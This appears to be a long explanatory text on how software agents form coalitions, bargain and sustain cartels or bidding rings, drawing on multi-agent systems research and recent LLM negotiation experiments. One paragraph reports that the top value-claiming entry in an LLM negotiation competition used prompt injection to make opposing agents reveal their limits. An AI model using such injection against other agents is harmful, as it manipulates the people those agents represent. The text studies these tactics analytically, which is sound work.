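| Price of an hour's computing | Working apart | Joint plan after 1 hour | Joint plan after 10 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 euro | 202 | 211 | 180 |
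| 5 euros | 210 | 215 | 220 |

The companies should join up if computing time costs 1 euro an hour, but stay apart if it costs 5 euros. At the 5-euro rate, a program that finds the 170-euro plan in four hours would lower the joint cost to 190 euros and make the coalition worthwhile again, even though the vans, roads and parcels are the same.

Stability can change for the same reason. In the three-company example with savings of 150, suppose the plan for all three needs computing time that costs 20 euros, while a plan for two needs almost none. The net saving for all three is then 130, which is less than 135, so the core is empty.

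Sandholm and Lesser tested their theory on vehicle routing, using real deliveries from five dispatch centres, and gave a fuller account two years later in *Coalitions among computationally bounded agents* (1997). The routing problems were too large for any computer of the time to solve exactly. With all five centres, the best structure paired two and left the other three on their own, whether or not routes had a maximum length. In some smaller groups, the centres did best together only when computing was cheap.

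The 1995 paper called agents "colluding" when they coordinated by solving a joint optimisation problem. The term referred to sharing vans and did not imply harm to customers.

### Agents that choose inconsistently

An LLM agent may answer the same question differently when asked twice, a difficulty these models did not account for. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, ran 2,400 trials with agents based on GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3, all now several generations old. The agents had different skills and stated which coalition they would prefer. A result counted as stable if no single agent wanted to move to another coalition or work alone. Unlike the core, this test ignores groups that would leave together, but it counts an agent's wish to move even if the coalition it would join does not want it.

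With an ordinary prompt, 41.8% of the results were stable. Telling the agents to reason step by step raised this to 58.4%, and a prompt that led them through five steps of comparing coalitions raised it to 73.2%. A greedy matching method reached 52.1%.

Guo and colleagues argue that consistency matters more for stability than good judgement. An agent that always prefers the same inferior coalition will stay in it, while one that keeps changing its mind will upset any arrangement. They proved a lower bound on the chance of a stable result, and this bound falls with every close decision the agents face. If an agent repeats its choice 95% of the time and its decisions are independent, the chance that it does so in all of 10 close decisions is about 60%, and in all of 50 about 8%. The theorem therefore guarantees little for a large population, though the actual chance of stability might be much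 higher than the bound.

The stability rates are also hard to interpret. Guo and colleagues value each coalition with a formula that subtracts a coordination cost. In their worked example, this cost is so high that each of the three agents would earn about 0.3 alone and about 0.1 in a pair, so the only stable result is no coalition at all. A high stability rate could therefore partly reflect cases where agents were right to stay apart.

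### One agent under several names

All of these methods assume that everyone knows how many agents there are. On the internet, one agent can register under several names, or several can pose as one. Yokoo and colleagues studied how this affects the division of gains when nobody can detect it.

In one example, a task worth 1 needs the skills a, b and c. One agent has a and the other has b and c. Neither can do the task alone, so the Shapley value gives each 1/2. If the second agent registers as two agents, one with b and one with c, there appear to be three indispensable agents. Each identity then gets 1/3, so the second agent collects 2/3 for the same work.

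Yokoo and colleagues concluded that no rule can be proof against false names if it also pays out the whole value and treats agents alike when their contributions are alike. Such a rule must give two indispensable agents 1/2 each and three indispensable agents 1/3 each, so one of the two can raise its share from 1/2 to 2/3 by posing as two agents that are both indispensable.

Agents can also gain by merging. In the earlier example, where the task needs a and either b or c, the holders of b and c compete for the same job. Under the Shapley value they get 1/6 each, or 1/3 in total. If they register as one agent, the holder of a cannot do the task without them, and they get 1/2. They have formed a small cartel by agreeing not to compete, which reduces the share of the holder of a from 2/3 to 1/2.

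One remedy is to calculate a payoff for each skill instead of each name, and give each agent the sum for the skills it declares. Splitting and merging then don't change the total payoff, but an agent may gain by hiding a skill. For example, if one agent holds both b and c and declares both, it gets 1/3 in total. If it declares only b, then a and b are both indispensable and it gets 1/2.

Yokoo and colleagues therefore proposed the anonymity-proof core. For every set of skills that agents might declare, the rule fixes in advance a payment for each skill, so that no group gains by leaving and no agent gains by hiding a skill. This protects against all three tricks and any mixture of them, but the result can be harsh. In the example, a must get everything whenever a, b and c are all present. Then b must also get nothing when c is not declared, because otherwise an agent with both b and c would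 hide c. As a result, an agent that really has only b is paid nothing, even though the task is impossible without it.

The anonymity-proof core may also be empty, even when every set of skills has a non-empty core. Yokoo and colleagues proposed a looser version that always exists, but under it some groups still have a reason to leave.

The rule is also long, because the designer does not know which skills the agents will have and must specify a division for every possible set of skills. Ohta, Iwasaki and Yokoo (2006), in *A Compact Representation Scheme for Coalitional Games in Open Anonymous Environments*, found a shorter way to write it, but its length still grows exponentially in the worst case.

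*Anonymity-proof Shapley Value* (Ohta, Conitzer and colleagues, 2008) proposes a solution that needs less computation. The designer calculates one division for the full set of possible skills. When only some of them appear, the rule divides whatever they earn in the same proportions. In the example, a, b and c get 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, so if only a and b appear, they get 4/5 and 1/5. An agent with b and c gets 1/3 if it declares both and 1/5 if it hides c, so it has no reason to hide a skill. The rule is somewhat less fair, however, because a gets four times as much as b even when c is absent and the two are equally necessary. A group might also gain by leaving.

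Both solutions assume that every skill is unique and that no agent can claim one it lacks. Software is easy to copy, so the first assumption may often fail for AI agents. Yokoo and colleagues also proved that, under the ordinary Shapley value, working out whether an agent would gain by using false names is NP-complete. They suggested that this difficulty might deter some cheats. The protection is probably weak, since the worst cases may be rare and anyone can find the split in the three-skill example by hand.

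### The same weaknesses in a cartel

A cartel can break up for the same reasons as a useful coalition, because members of either stay only while they expect to do better inside. In the earlier price example, the three delivery agents together earn 480 euros a day at 7 euros a parcel, and one that drops to 5 alone earns 220. If every agent expected the others to stay at 7, the cartel would have to pay each of them 220 to stay, or 660 in all, which is more than the 480 it earns. If an agent expects the others to drop to 5 as well, it expects to earn only 100 outside the cartel, so an equal share of 160 is enough to keep it in.

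Cartel members that sell thousands of products need to work out a joint price for each, and may give up if the calculation costs more than it earns. Cheaper computing and better algorithms remove this obstacle, as they do for companies that pool routes. A member that chooses inconsistently can disrupt a price agreement as easily as a delivery schedule.

False names could break up a cartel that pools its profits and pays each registered member an equal share. If one of the three agents registers twice, the cartel pays four shares of 120 euros, and the cheat collects 240. The other two still earn more than the 100 they would get by competing. If the cheat registers three times, each share falls to 96, and the honest members do better by leaving. A cartel could protect itself much as a useful coalition could, for instance by paying each member according to the parcels it delivers, however many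 names it uses.

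## How do agents bargain, and how do they keep a deal without a court?

The core and the Shapley value describe finished agreements. To reach one, agents need common rules for making offers, responding to them and ending the negotiation. Researchers call these rules a protocol. Each agent chooses among the moves the protocol allows, using a strategy the others cannot see.

### Announce, bid, award

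In the contract net, which Sandholm adapted for delivery companies, a manager announces a task, agents that could do it send bids, and the manager picks one as the contractor. In *The Contract Net Protocol*, Smith (1980) also let a contractor announce parts of its task to other agents, so work could spread through a network without a central planner.

Unlike Smith's cooperative machines, rival agents have a reason to inflate their bids. In *Consenting Agents*, the text of a 1993 lecture, Rosenschein and Zlotkin imagined a telephone that collects bids from three long-distance carriers for each call. Suppose the carriers could profitably carry a call for 18, 20 and 23 cents a minute. If the lowest bidder wins and is paid what it bid, the 18-cent carrier may bid 21 because it expects the others to bid at least 22, and lose the call to the 20-cent carrier. If the lowest bidder is instead paid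 the second-lowest bid, its own bid doesn't affect how much it is paid, so the 18-cent carrier does best to bid its true 18 cents, and it receives 20.

This rule removes the incentive for one carrier to cheat alone, but two carriers can still gain by cheating together. If the 20-cent carrier agreed to bid 25, the winner would receive 23 cents and could share the extra 3 cents with its partner.

### Concession by concession

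Two agents that would both gain from a deal may still disagree about its terms. Rosenschein and Zlotkin's monotonic concession protocol, which Endriss (2006) reviews in *Monotonic Concession Protocols for Multilateral Negotiation*, lets them make concessions over several rounds. In each round, both agents make a proposal at the same time, and after the first round each must either offer the other something better or repeat its last proposal. They have a deal when either agent finds the other's proposal at least as good as its own. If both repeat their proposals in the same round, the talks end and neither gets anything.

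In an invented example, companies A and B can divide their districts in four ways:

| Plan | A saves (euros a day) | B saves (euros a day) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 10 | 700 |
| 2 | 50 | 24 | 1,200 |
| 3 | 40 | 36 | 1,440 |
| 4 | 20 | 45 | 900 |

A opens with plan 1 and B with plan 4. To decide who should give way, the agents can use a rule that the economist Frederik Zeuthen proposed in 1930. Each agent's willingness to risk conflict is

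(value of its own proposal − value of the other's proposal) / value of its own proposal,

with both values measured by what that agent itself would get. The agent with the lower figure concedes, just enough to make the other's figure the lower one.

In the first round, A would lose 50 of its 70 euros by accepting plan 4, so its figure is 0.71. B would lose 35 of its 45 by accepting plan 1, so its figure is 0.78. A's figure is lower, so A concedes and proposes plan 2. In the second round, A would lose 30 of 50 (0.60) and B 21 of 45 (0.47), so B concedes and proposes plan 3. In the third round, A would lose only 10 of 50 (0.20) and B 12 of 36 (0.33), so A accepts plan 3.

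John Harsanyi later gave a reason for the rule, and Endriss (2006) explains it in the lecture slides *Bilateral Negotiation*. Suppose A holds out for 70 euros and B refuses with probability p. A can expect (1 − p) × 70 euros from holding out and would get 20 for certain by accepting B's offer, so A does better by holding out only if p is below about 0.71. This figure is the highest risk of a breakdown that A should take, and the agent with the lower figure concedes.

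Two agents that follow the rule always end up with the plan that has the highest product, which here is plan 3. Plan 1 would save 4 euros more in total, but plan 3 has a higher product because it divides the savings more evenly.

The rule can fail at the last step. If the final two proposals have equal products, both agents should concede and let a coin decide. But an agent that expects the other to concede does better by standing firm, and if both stand firm they get nothing. The agents can choose at random whether to concede, but then they sometimes miss a deal both wanted. They could also skip the rounds, make one proposal each, and adopt the one with the higher product, though Endriss asks why anyone would agree to that.

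Another difficulty is that an agent must know what the other wants before it can make a concession. An agent can also gain by lying about its work. In one of Endriss's examples, Ann and Bob each have letters for the same two addresses, which are 1 and 2 kilometres from the post office in different directions. If they split the addresses, whoever takes the near one saves 4 kilometres of walking and the other saves 2. Tossing a coin to decide who goes where saves each of them 3 kilometres on average. If Bob hides his letter for the near address, sending him to the far one would appear to save him nothing, so the protocol sends him to the near one. He then saves 4 kilometres every time and delivers the hidden letter while he is there.

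With three or more agents, it is no longer clear what counts as a concession, and Endriss compares seven definitions. If a new proposal only has to be better for one of the other agents, an agent can alternate between two proposals forever, pleasing a different rival each time. Bargaining in pairs can miss deals that would benefit everyone. Suppose each of three agents holds its second choice among three items, while its left-hand neighbour holds its favourite and its right-hand neighbour holds its least favourite. Any swap between two agents leaves one with its last choice, but if all three pass their items to the right, each gets its favourite.

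### What delay costs

Under Zeuthen's rule, agents make concessions because they risk a breakdown, while in the model of alternating offers that Ariel Rubinstein published in 1982, they have a reason to agree because a gain loses value with delay. One agent proposes how to divide a gain of 1. The other accepts, or refuses and makes its own proposal in the next round, with no limit on the number of rounds. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the value of a gain in the next round as a fraction of the value of the same gain now.

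Let x be the share that an agent can keep when it is its turn to propose. An agent that refuses an offer will be the proposer in the next round and keep x then, which is worth δx to it now. The first proposer therefore has to offer δx and no more:

1 − x = δx, so x = 1 / (1 + δ).

If δ is 0.5, the first proposer keeps two thirds. If δ is 0.9, it keeps about 53%, and the other agent accepts at once because it would gain nothing by waiting. Programs that exchange offers in milliseconds lose very little per round, so going first should hardly matter to them. Patience still matters, because by the same reasoning, if A loses 0.1% of the value each round and B loses 0.2%, A gets about two thirds whoever begins.

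*Negotiation and cooperation in multi-agent environments* (Kraus, 1997) adapts the model to servers that store data for paying users in different regions. When new datasets arrive, the servers must agree where to store each one. One server proposes a complete allocation, and each of the others accepts, rejects or walks out. If they all accept, the servers carry it out. If any server walks out, the talks end. Otherwise, the next server makes a proposal. Delay is bad for the servers because nobody can use the new data until they agree.

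Rubinstein's result had to be adapted because there were more than two servers, and they had a finite number of possible allocations rather than a sum they could divide anywhere. The servers also had to work out their own strategies, since no designer could know in advance which datasets would arrive. The payoffs also needed a formula that covered storage costs, retrieval costs and distances. Kraus and colleagues found simple, stable strategies that led to agreement without delay and to better results than the fixed allocation rule then in use. Kraus recommended such bargaining models only for a handful of agents, and coalition theories for a few dozen.

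### Exchange in small pieces

After two agents agree on a price, one can still take the goods and disappear without paying. Sandholm (1999), in *eMediator*, pointed out that a shopping agent can vanish by ending its own process, and that its victim cannot sue without knowing who was behind the agent. An escrow company could hold the buyer's money until the goods arrived, but at the time such companies charged about 5% of the price.

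In *Equilibrium Analysis of the Possibilities of Unenforced Exchange in Multiagent Systems*, Sandholm and Lesser (1995) showed that two agents can sometimes trade without an enforcer by splitting the goods and the payment into pieces, so that at each step both gain more by continuing than by leaving with what they have.

Suppose one agent sells another a set of traffic data for 80 euros. The whole set is worth 100 euros to the buyer, and collecting it costs the seller 60, spread evenly over the data. The exchange is safe as long as the amount still owed is no less than the seller's remaining cost and no more than the value of the remaining data to the buyer. These are the largest steps that meet both conditions:

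| Step | Still owed (euros) | Value of remaining data to the buyer | Seller's remaining cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 80 | 100 | 60 |
| Buyer pays 20 | 60 | 100 | 60 |
| Seller sends 40% of the data | 60 | 60 | 36 |
| Buyer pays 24 | 36 | 60 | 36 |
| Seller sends another 24% | 36 | 36 | 21.60 |

Each delivery can cover at most 40% of the remaining data, so the exchange never fully finishes. If the last of the data arrives before the last payment, the buyer has no reason to make that payment. If the last payment comes first, the seller has no reason to collect the remaining data. An agent that foresees this has less reason to make the preceding move, so the exchange can unravel backward from the end, as a cartel can when its members know which day will be its last.

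The problem disappears if the seller loses nothing by handing over the last piece, as with a password for files that the buyer already has. Reputation can also help. In Sandholm's planning program, both users entered how much gain they would give up to avoid a reputation for cheating. If each would give up 2 euros, the traffic data can change hands in five deliveries. The method suits data and computing time, which are easy to divide, but doesn't work for indivisible goods such as a chair. Sandholm and Lesser found a fast way to plan the deliveries when the pieces are independent, but planning is much harder when the value of one piece depends on the others. *(Im)possibility of Safe Exchange Mechanism Design* also considers a trusted third party that steps in only if an exchange fails.

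Courts won't enforce an agreement to fix prices, so cartel members also have to keep their deals without one. They can treat each day's prices as one small part of a long exchange.

### Paying to leave

Even an honest agent may want to leave a deal when circumstances change. In the original contract net, a manager could cancel a half-finished task and pay the contractor nothing, which only a contractor with no interests of its own would accept. Protocols for self-interested agents usually made every contract binding, which is one reason Sandholm's 1993 delivery agents occasionally lost money.

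In *Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach*, Sandholm and Lesser (2001) proposed a type of contract they had first presented in 1996. It sets a penalty for each agent, and either agent can leave the contract by paying its penalty to the other. The usual alternative is a contract that lists what happens in each possible future event, but the list can become enormous, and an agent may lie about events that only it can observe.

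A withdrawal fee can make a deal possible where a binding contract could not. Suppose a shop needs a delivery next week. By then, the cheapest carrier is equally likely to charge 40 or 120 euros, an average of 80, so the shop won't commit to paying more than 80 now. One carrier has an offer of other work that day for 90 euros, which it can still accept later, so it won't commit to the delivery for less than 90. If they agree on 100 euros and let the shop withdraw for 10, the shop pays either 40 + 10 or 100, an average of 75 instead of the 80 it would expect to pay without a contract. The carrier gets 100 euros instead of 90 either way, because if the shop withdraws, the carrier keeps the 10-euro fee and takes the other job.

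Such contracts also save time because an agent can make offers to several partners at once, then pay to leave all but one. It can also bid using a rough estimate and do the full calculation only if it wins.

An agent may hesitate to leave even when leaving would pay, because the other might leave first and owe it the penalty. Suppose a contract has a price of 100 euros and penalties of 10, the buyer finds an alternative at 85, and there is an even chance that the seller is about to withdraw. If both withdraw, both pay. The buyer can then expect to spend 90 euros if it withdraws and 87.50 if it waits. In general, if the price is p, the buyer's penalty is a and the seller withdraws with probability q, the buyer should withdraw only for an offer below

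p − a / (1 − q).

For this reason, both sides may wait and remain in a contract that neither wants. Sandholm and Lesser proved that, even so, these contracts can raise both sides' expected gain. But someone has to collect the penalty. An agent that can disappear with the goods can also disappear without paying the 10-euro penalty, so it would have to leave a deposit with someone both sides trust.

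### How language-model agents bargain

The protocols described so far use numbers and fixed moves, but LLM agents mostly bargain in ordinary sentences. In Project Deal, which Anthropic ran in December 2025, agents for 69 employees had to find buyers, haggle and close deals in an office chat channel, with a budget of $100 each. Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel. Goods changed hands in only one of them, where the agents made 186 deals. In two of the four, each person had an even chance of being represented by Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model, or the smaller Haiku 4.5.

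People with Opus completed about two more deals on average than people with Haiku. Across all four markets, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller for the same item, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The median price was $12, so these differences are large. One broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was the seller and $38 when Haiku was. Anthropic cautions that the estimates may be too high if Opus agents also picked better opportunities.

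The people with the weaker agent did not seem to notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Opus deals 4.05 and Haiku deals 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 the Haiku result, a difference that could easily be chance.

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger test that compared instructions instead of models. In a competition run by MIT researchers, 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote instructions for negotiating agents. All the agents used GPT-4o-mini, a small model that is now long out of date. They held about 120,000 negotiations over a lease, a job offer and the price of a chair.

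Agents with warmer instructions, written to be friendly and sympathetic, reached agreement more often. This earned them more points overall in the lease and job negotiations, where both sides could gain by trading concessions, but they got worse terms in the deals they reached. Agents with more dominant instructions got better terms in their deals but created less joint value. These are correlations, since nobody assigned the styles at random. Another model, GPT-4.5, scored the instructions for warmth and dominance.

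The entry that claimed the most value relied on prompt injection, the insertion of text that the other model treats as a command. It made opponents reveal what they were prepared to offer, then pressed them whenever they proposed anything worse. Zeuthen's rule assumes that each agent knows the other's valuations, and this entry extracted them from its opponents. The other agents rated it among the worst 4% to deal with, which kept it from winning the overall prize. The overall winner prepared at length before each negotiation and was protected against leaking its plans. It reached a deal 81% of the time and ranked in the top 7% for the value it claimed.

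In Project Deal, telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on what it sold or what it paid. The two results may not conflict, because 69 people are probably too few to reveal a modest effect, and the experiments used different models. Neither experiment tested whether agents keep a deal, because Anthropic's participants were colleagues who met to swap the goods themselves, and the agents in the competition never had to deliver anything.

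### Bargaining among thousands

Krier thinks that personal AI agents could remove most of the costs that now keep people from negotiating private deals. Krier works on policy at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay that makes this case, *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, in a personal capacity. The economist Ronald Coase had argued that if bargaining costs were low, a polluter and a neighbour could settle their dispute privately, with a payment that left both better off. In practice, finding everyone affected, negotiating with them and enforcing the result usually costs too much, so governments impose general rules instead. A delivery truck's agent might instead pay a fee to residents who object to diesel fumes, or take another street if that is cheaper. If a factory wanted to pollute more, the agents of 10,000 residents could join together almost instantly and name one price.

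One objection is that a single resident can hold out for an absurd sum. Krier suggests that neighbours form a club in which each privately enters the lowest payment they would accept. The software makes one offer to the developer, and everyone receives the same amount, so no one should gain by asking for more. This does not work if everyone has to agree. Suppose three owners would accept 10, 20 and 30 euros. The common payment must then be at least 30, and if the third owner claims 40, it rises to 40, so that owner gains from the false claim as long as the developer still accepts. Krier also suggests a regular tax on whatever value an owner claims, but a holdout would be unlikely to volunteer for it.

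Krier also considers what happens when some people have better agents than others. Krier predicts that good agents will become cheap, much as a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's, and proposes public vouchers for people who cannot afford one. Krier also expects competition to drive out agents that serve their users badly. Project Deal gives some reason to doubt this, because users are unlikely to abandon an agent if they do not notice its poor results. Even with equal agents, a poor farmer might sell the right to clean air cheaply because they need cash. Krier accepts that deciding who starts with which rights is a political matter.

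Krier's system leaves much of the negotiating to agents but still relies on the state for enforcement. Automated escrow and reputation might secure small deals, but Krier says a court must be able to force a delivery company to pay a fee it agreed to. The state would also have to forbid acts too dangerous to put a price on, such as releasing a pathogen.

Agents for 10,000 competing sellers could also join together almost instantly and set a single price. The customers' agents could then band together and pay the sellers to lower it, but the customers would be paying for a lower price that they used to get through competition at no charge.

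## What holds a cartel together?

Each of the three delivery agents had to weigh one day's gain from undercutting, which economists call a deviation, against the profits it would lose later. A short calculation shows how much weight the agents must give those later profits for a cartel to last.

Take two sellers of the same product. Customers all buy from the cheaper one, and half go to each if the prices are equal. When the sellers compete, they undercut each other until neither makes a profit. At the monopoly benchmark, the price that maximises their joint profit, they earn π a day between them, or π/2 each. If one of them lowers its price by a cent, it takes almost the whole of π that day. Suppose the other then charges the competitive price for good, so that the cheat earns nothing from the next day on. With a discount factor of δ, sharing the profit forever is worth

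π/2 + δπ/2 + δ²π/2 + … = (π/2) / (1 − δ),

while cheating is worth π once. Sharing is at least as good if (π/2) / (1 − δ) ≥ π, which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/2.

The threshold depends on what cheating earns and how much the punishment hurts. If a member earns C a day inside the cartel, D on the day it cheats and N on each day afterwards, it stays as long as

δ ≥ (D − C) / (D − N).

For the three delivery agents that charge 7 euros a parcel, C is 160, D is 220 and N is 100, so the threshold is again 1/2. If an agent could earn 280 on the day it cheated, the threshold would rise to 2/3.

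The threat to return to the competitive price if the other seller cheats is partly believable, because once one seller charges that price, the other can do no better than to match it. But both would gain by agreeing to restart the cartel, and a seller that expects to be forgiven has less reason not to cheat.

Sellers are usually patient enough to sustain a cartel. If a rival takes L days to notice a price cut, the two-seller condition becomes δᴸ ≥ 1/2. At an interest rate of 5% a year, a seller would have to hide its price cut for about 14 years before cheating became profitable. That time is shorter if the market might close tomorrow, because the discount factor must also account for that risk. In this simple market, a rival would notice a price cut within a day because it would lose every customer at once. In most real markets, it would lose only a few customers and might put the loss down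 to bad luck.

### Telling a cheat from a bad week

Competitors can see a posted price but not a discount that a seller offers one customer in private. Stigler (1964) therefore treated policing a price agreement as an information problem, in which members must infer from their own sales whether someone is cheating. *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) compares this to a game of dice, in which a player who loses more often than expected may just be unlucky but will eventually conclude that the die is unfair.

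Suppose six sellers charge the same price and 60 customers choose among them at random, so each seller expects 10. A seller that gets only 6 has little evidence that another is cheating, because it would get 6 or fewer by chance about 11% of the time. With 600 customers, each seller expects 100, and one would get 60 or fewer by chance less than once in 100,000 times. Cheating is therefore hardest to detect when the cheat takes few customers and the other sellers have little data.

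Cartels can also get information about their members from outsiders. Members of one real cartel hired an international accounting firm to audit their sales reports. Stigler pointed out that public authorities often provide such information free. When a city opens sealed bids in public and reads out each bidder's name and price, every member of the cartel learns at once who broke the agreement.

### Price wars without a cheat

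In 1984 the economists Edward Green and Robert Porter showed how a cartel can work even when its members cannot tell cheating from weak demand. In their model, each seller decides how much to produce and sees only the market price, which may be low because a rival produced too much or because customers bought less. The sellers agree in advance that whenever the price falls below a certain level, they will all compete for a fixed time and then return to the cartel.

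A simplified version with two sellers shows why they need the price wars. Suppose the cartel earns each seller 100 euros on an ordinary day, but on one day in ten, at random, no customers come. A seller with no sales cannot tell whether no customers came or the other seller undercut it. The discount factor is 0.9 per day. If the sellers respond to a day without sales with one day of competition, a seller that cheats gains 100 euros and loses only 74 in later profits, so cheating is profitable. Two days of competition raise the loss to 131 euros, which makes cheating unprofitable.

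So neither seller cheats, and each knows that the other hasn't. They still have to hold a two-day price war after every day without customers, because if they ignored such a day, either could cheat and blame a lack of customers. On average, they spend two days in every twelve in a price war. The cartel is then worth 769 euros to each seller, compared with 900 if they could see each other's prices. Competing forever after the first day without customers would also deter cheating, but the cartel would then be worth only 474 euros to each. If customers stayed away on half of all days, no price war, however long, would make the scheme work.

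An outsider who sees occasional price collapses therefore cannot conclude that the sellers are competing. In this example, customers face the cartel's price on ten days out of twelve.

### Rings at auctions

The US General Accounting Office noted in 1990 that over half of the criminal restraint-of-trade cases the Justice Department filed between 1982 and 1988 involved auction markets. A cartel of bidders is called a bidding ring. Multi-agent researchers faced the problem of bidding rings early because they used auctions to allocate tasks and computing time. Many of them recommended the Vickrey auction, which encourages honest bids by charging the highest bidder, who wins, only the second-highest bid.

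At the 1996 International Conference on Multi-Agent Systems, Sandholm warned that a ring of colluding bidders can easily exploit the Vickrey auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Suppose one bidder values an item at 20 and all the others value it at 18. If they compete, the first bidder wins and pays 18. If they form a ring, the first bidder bids 20, the others bid 5, and the first bidder pays 5. Another member could break the agreement and bid 17, but it would still lose. To win, it would have to bid more than 20 and then pay 20 for an item it values at 18. The ring therefore needs no threat of later punishment to deter cheating.

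Rasmusen (1999), in *Auctions*, compares types of auction using nearly the same figures. In an English auction, where bidders call out rising prices, a cheat also gains nothing, because the designated winner can respond by bidding up to 20. In a first-price auction, bidders submit sealed bids and the winner pays what it bid, so the designated winner has to bid low to profit from the agreement. If it bids 6, one of the others can bid 7 and gain 11. The designated winner can prevent this only by bidding 18, which is what it would have paid without a ring. Rasmusen concludes that a seller who fears collusion will choose the first-price auction.

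### Coordinators and bidding clubs

The ring in this example leaves the losing bidders with nothing, so they have little reason to join. Graham and Marshall (1987) described a way to pay them at second-price and English auctions. The members first hold a private auction, called a knockout, and only its winner competes seriously in the real one. If that member wins the real auction, it pays its whole gain from the collusion (13 in the example) to an outsider who runs the scheme, called the ring centre. The ring centre pays every member a fixed sum in advance, set so that the centre breaks even on average. If the average gain were 13 and the ring had four members, each would get 3.25.

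First-price auctions are harder to rig, and in a one-off auction bidders have no later chance to punish a member who cheats. Leyton-Brown, Shoham and Tennenholtz (2000) nevertheless designed "bidding clubs" for several kinds of auction, including first-price auctions. A coordinator invites bidders, who can refuse, and then holds a private auction among those who accept. In *Bidding Clubs in First-Price Auctions*, they compared the clubs to websites where buyers get a lower price by ordering together. They avoided the usual words "ring" and "cartel" because they thought "collusion" reflected the seller's point of view.

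A later version with a fourth author, *Collusion in Unrepeated, First-Price Auctions with an Uncertain Number of Participants*, sets out the scheme in full. The scheme relies on bidders in a first-price auction bidding less when they have fewer rivals. For instance, if values are spread evenly from zero upwards, each of N bidders should bid (N − 1)/N of its value. A bidder that values an item at 900 euros should then bid 750 against five rivals but 600 against two. The auctioneer announces how many bidders have registered, but nobody outside a club knows how many members its coordinator has kept away.

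The scheme works as follows:

1. Each invited bidder either tells the coordinator its value or declines.
2. If all accept, the coordinator enters only the member with the highest value. It bids what a bidder outside any club would bid with that value.
3. If this bid wins, the member pays it to the auctioneer. It also pays the coordinator the difference between this bid and the higher one that would have been right given how many members the club has.
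4. If anyone declines, the coordinator enters all the others separately. The auctioneer then announces a larger number, and bidders outside the club raise their bids.

The last step makes refusing costly, because an agent that declines faces higher bids in the same auction. The coordinator therefore does not need to threaten it with exclusion from future auctions. Members also have no reason to lie about their valuations, because each pays what an honest bidder with its information would choose to pay.

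In the paper's example, three organisations act as clubs, bidding for time on a computer cluster on behalf of their three, two and one campuses respectively. Each campus values the time at between 0 and 1,000 euros. A campus in the largest club values it at 900, and the club's coordinator bids 703. If the bid wins, the campus pays the coordinator 765. The coordinator pays the auctioneer 703, gives each of the club's three campuses 10, and keeps 32. If all six campuses had bid separately, the same campus would have bid 750, so the clubs cost the auctioneer 47 euros.

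Over many auctions, members pay on average what they would without clubs, minus what the coordinator gives back. Bidders outside the clubs are no worse off. The coordinators' profit and the money returned to members come entirely from the seller. The item still goes to the bidder who values it most, so a program that checked only for that would not detect a problem.

Clubs may also fail to form. If one invited bidder declines, the others do at least as well by declining too, so nobody joining is also an equilibrium. The coordinator also needs a good deal of control. Marshall and Marx, in *Bidder collusion* (2007), distinguish a ring centre that submits the members' bids from one that can only recommend them, and the clubs use the first, stronger kind.

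A member can get around this control with a second identity. It tells the coordinator that it places a low value on the item, then bids to win under another name. It faces fewer rivals because of the club but pays the coordinator nothing. Leyton-Brown and colleagues found that their scheme fails if members can do this undetected, and left open whether any ring in a first-price auction could still work under those conditions.

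### Two bids from one bidder

False names can also hurt the seller, especially in auctions of several items where bidders can make offers for combinations. The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, or VCG, extends the Vickrey auction to such cases. It accepts the combination of bids with the highest total and charges each winner

(the highest total the others could have had without it) − (the total the others get with it).

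With a single item, this is the second-highest bid. As in the Vickrey auction, a bidder acting alone under one name does best by bidding honestly.

Suppose a port is renting out two adjoining warehouse bays. A large carrier would pay 100 euros for both but has no use for just one. Two small carriers would each pay 30 euros for a single bay. If everyone bids honestly, the large carrier gets both bays and pays 60 euros, the total value the small carriers would have gotten from the bays if it hadn't bid.

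Now suppose that each small carrier bids 100 for its bay. Their bids add up to 200, so they win. If either one had not bid, the winning bids of the others would still total 100, so each small carrier pays nothing. The port's revenue falls from 60 euros to zero, and the bays go to carriers that value them at 60 in total instead of one that values them at 100. Neither small carrier gains by backing out, since its price depends only on the bids of others.

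Conitzer and Sandholm (2006) studied such failures in four settings, including auctions in which suppliers bid to sell to a buyer. For each setting, they gave an example in which adding colluding bidders makes the result much worse under VCG but not under a first-price rule. In the warehouse example, a first-price rule would make each small carrier pay the 100 it had bid for a bay worth 30. Conitzer and Sandholm also worked out the exact conditions under which this kind of collusion succeeds.

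A single program can pose as both small carriers. If it values the two bays at 60 in total, an honest bid loses to the large carrier. But if it registers twice and bids 100 under each name, it gets both bays for free, without having to persuade or pay a partner. Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara studied this as a new kind of fraud made possible by internet auctions. They proved that no auction for combinations of items can both always give the items to the bidders who value them most and be proof against false names. VCG is safe if a bidder never adds more to the total value by joining a larger group of bidders than by joining a smaller one. The warehouse example doesn't meet this condition, because one small carrier's bid may be useless without a matching bid for the other bay.

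The port could prevent the trick by renting out the bays only as a pair. But if the small carriers really valued their bays at 70 each, the large carrier would still get both, and the bays would be worth 100 to their user instead of 140. The small carriers could win only by bidding jointly, and a seller that is afraid of bidding rings may well forbid joint bids.

### What the seller can change

A seller can make collusion harder by switching from a second-price to a first-price auction. Rasmusen notes that if nobody colludes, both bring in the same revenue on average in the standard case, where bidders differ only in their private values. The drawback of a first-price auction is that bidders have to guess what others will bid, and may guess badly. In one of Rasmusen's examples, one bidder values an item at 102 and the other at either 0 or 100. Neither has a single best bid, so both choose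 partly at random, and the one who values the item less sometimes wins.

First-price auctions give less protection against collusion when the same bidders meet repeatedly. Aoyagi (2007) notes that bidders can then threaten to return to competitive bidding if anyone cheats. They can also share the gains by taking turns to win, which leaves no payments for an investigator to find.

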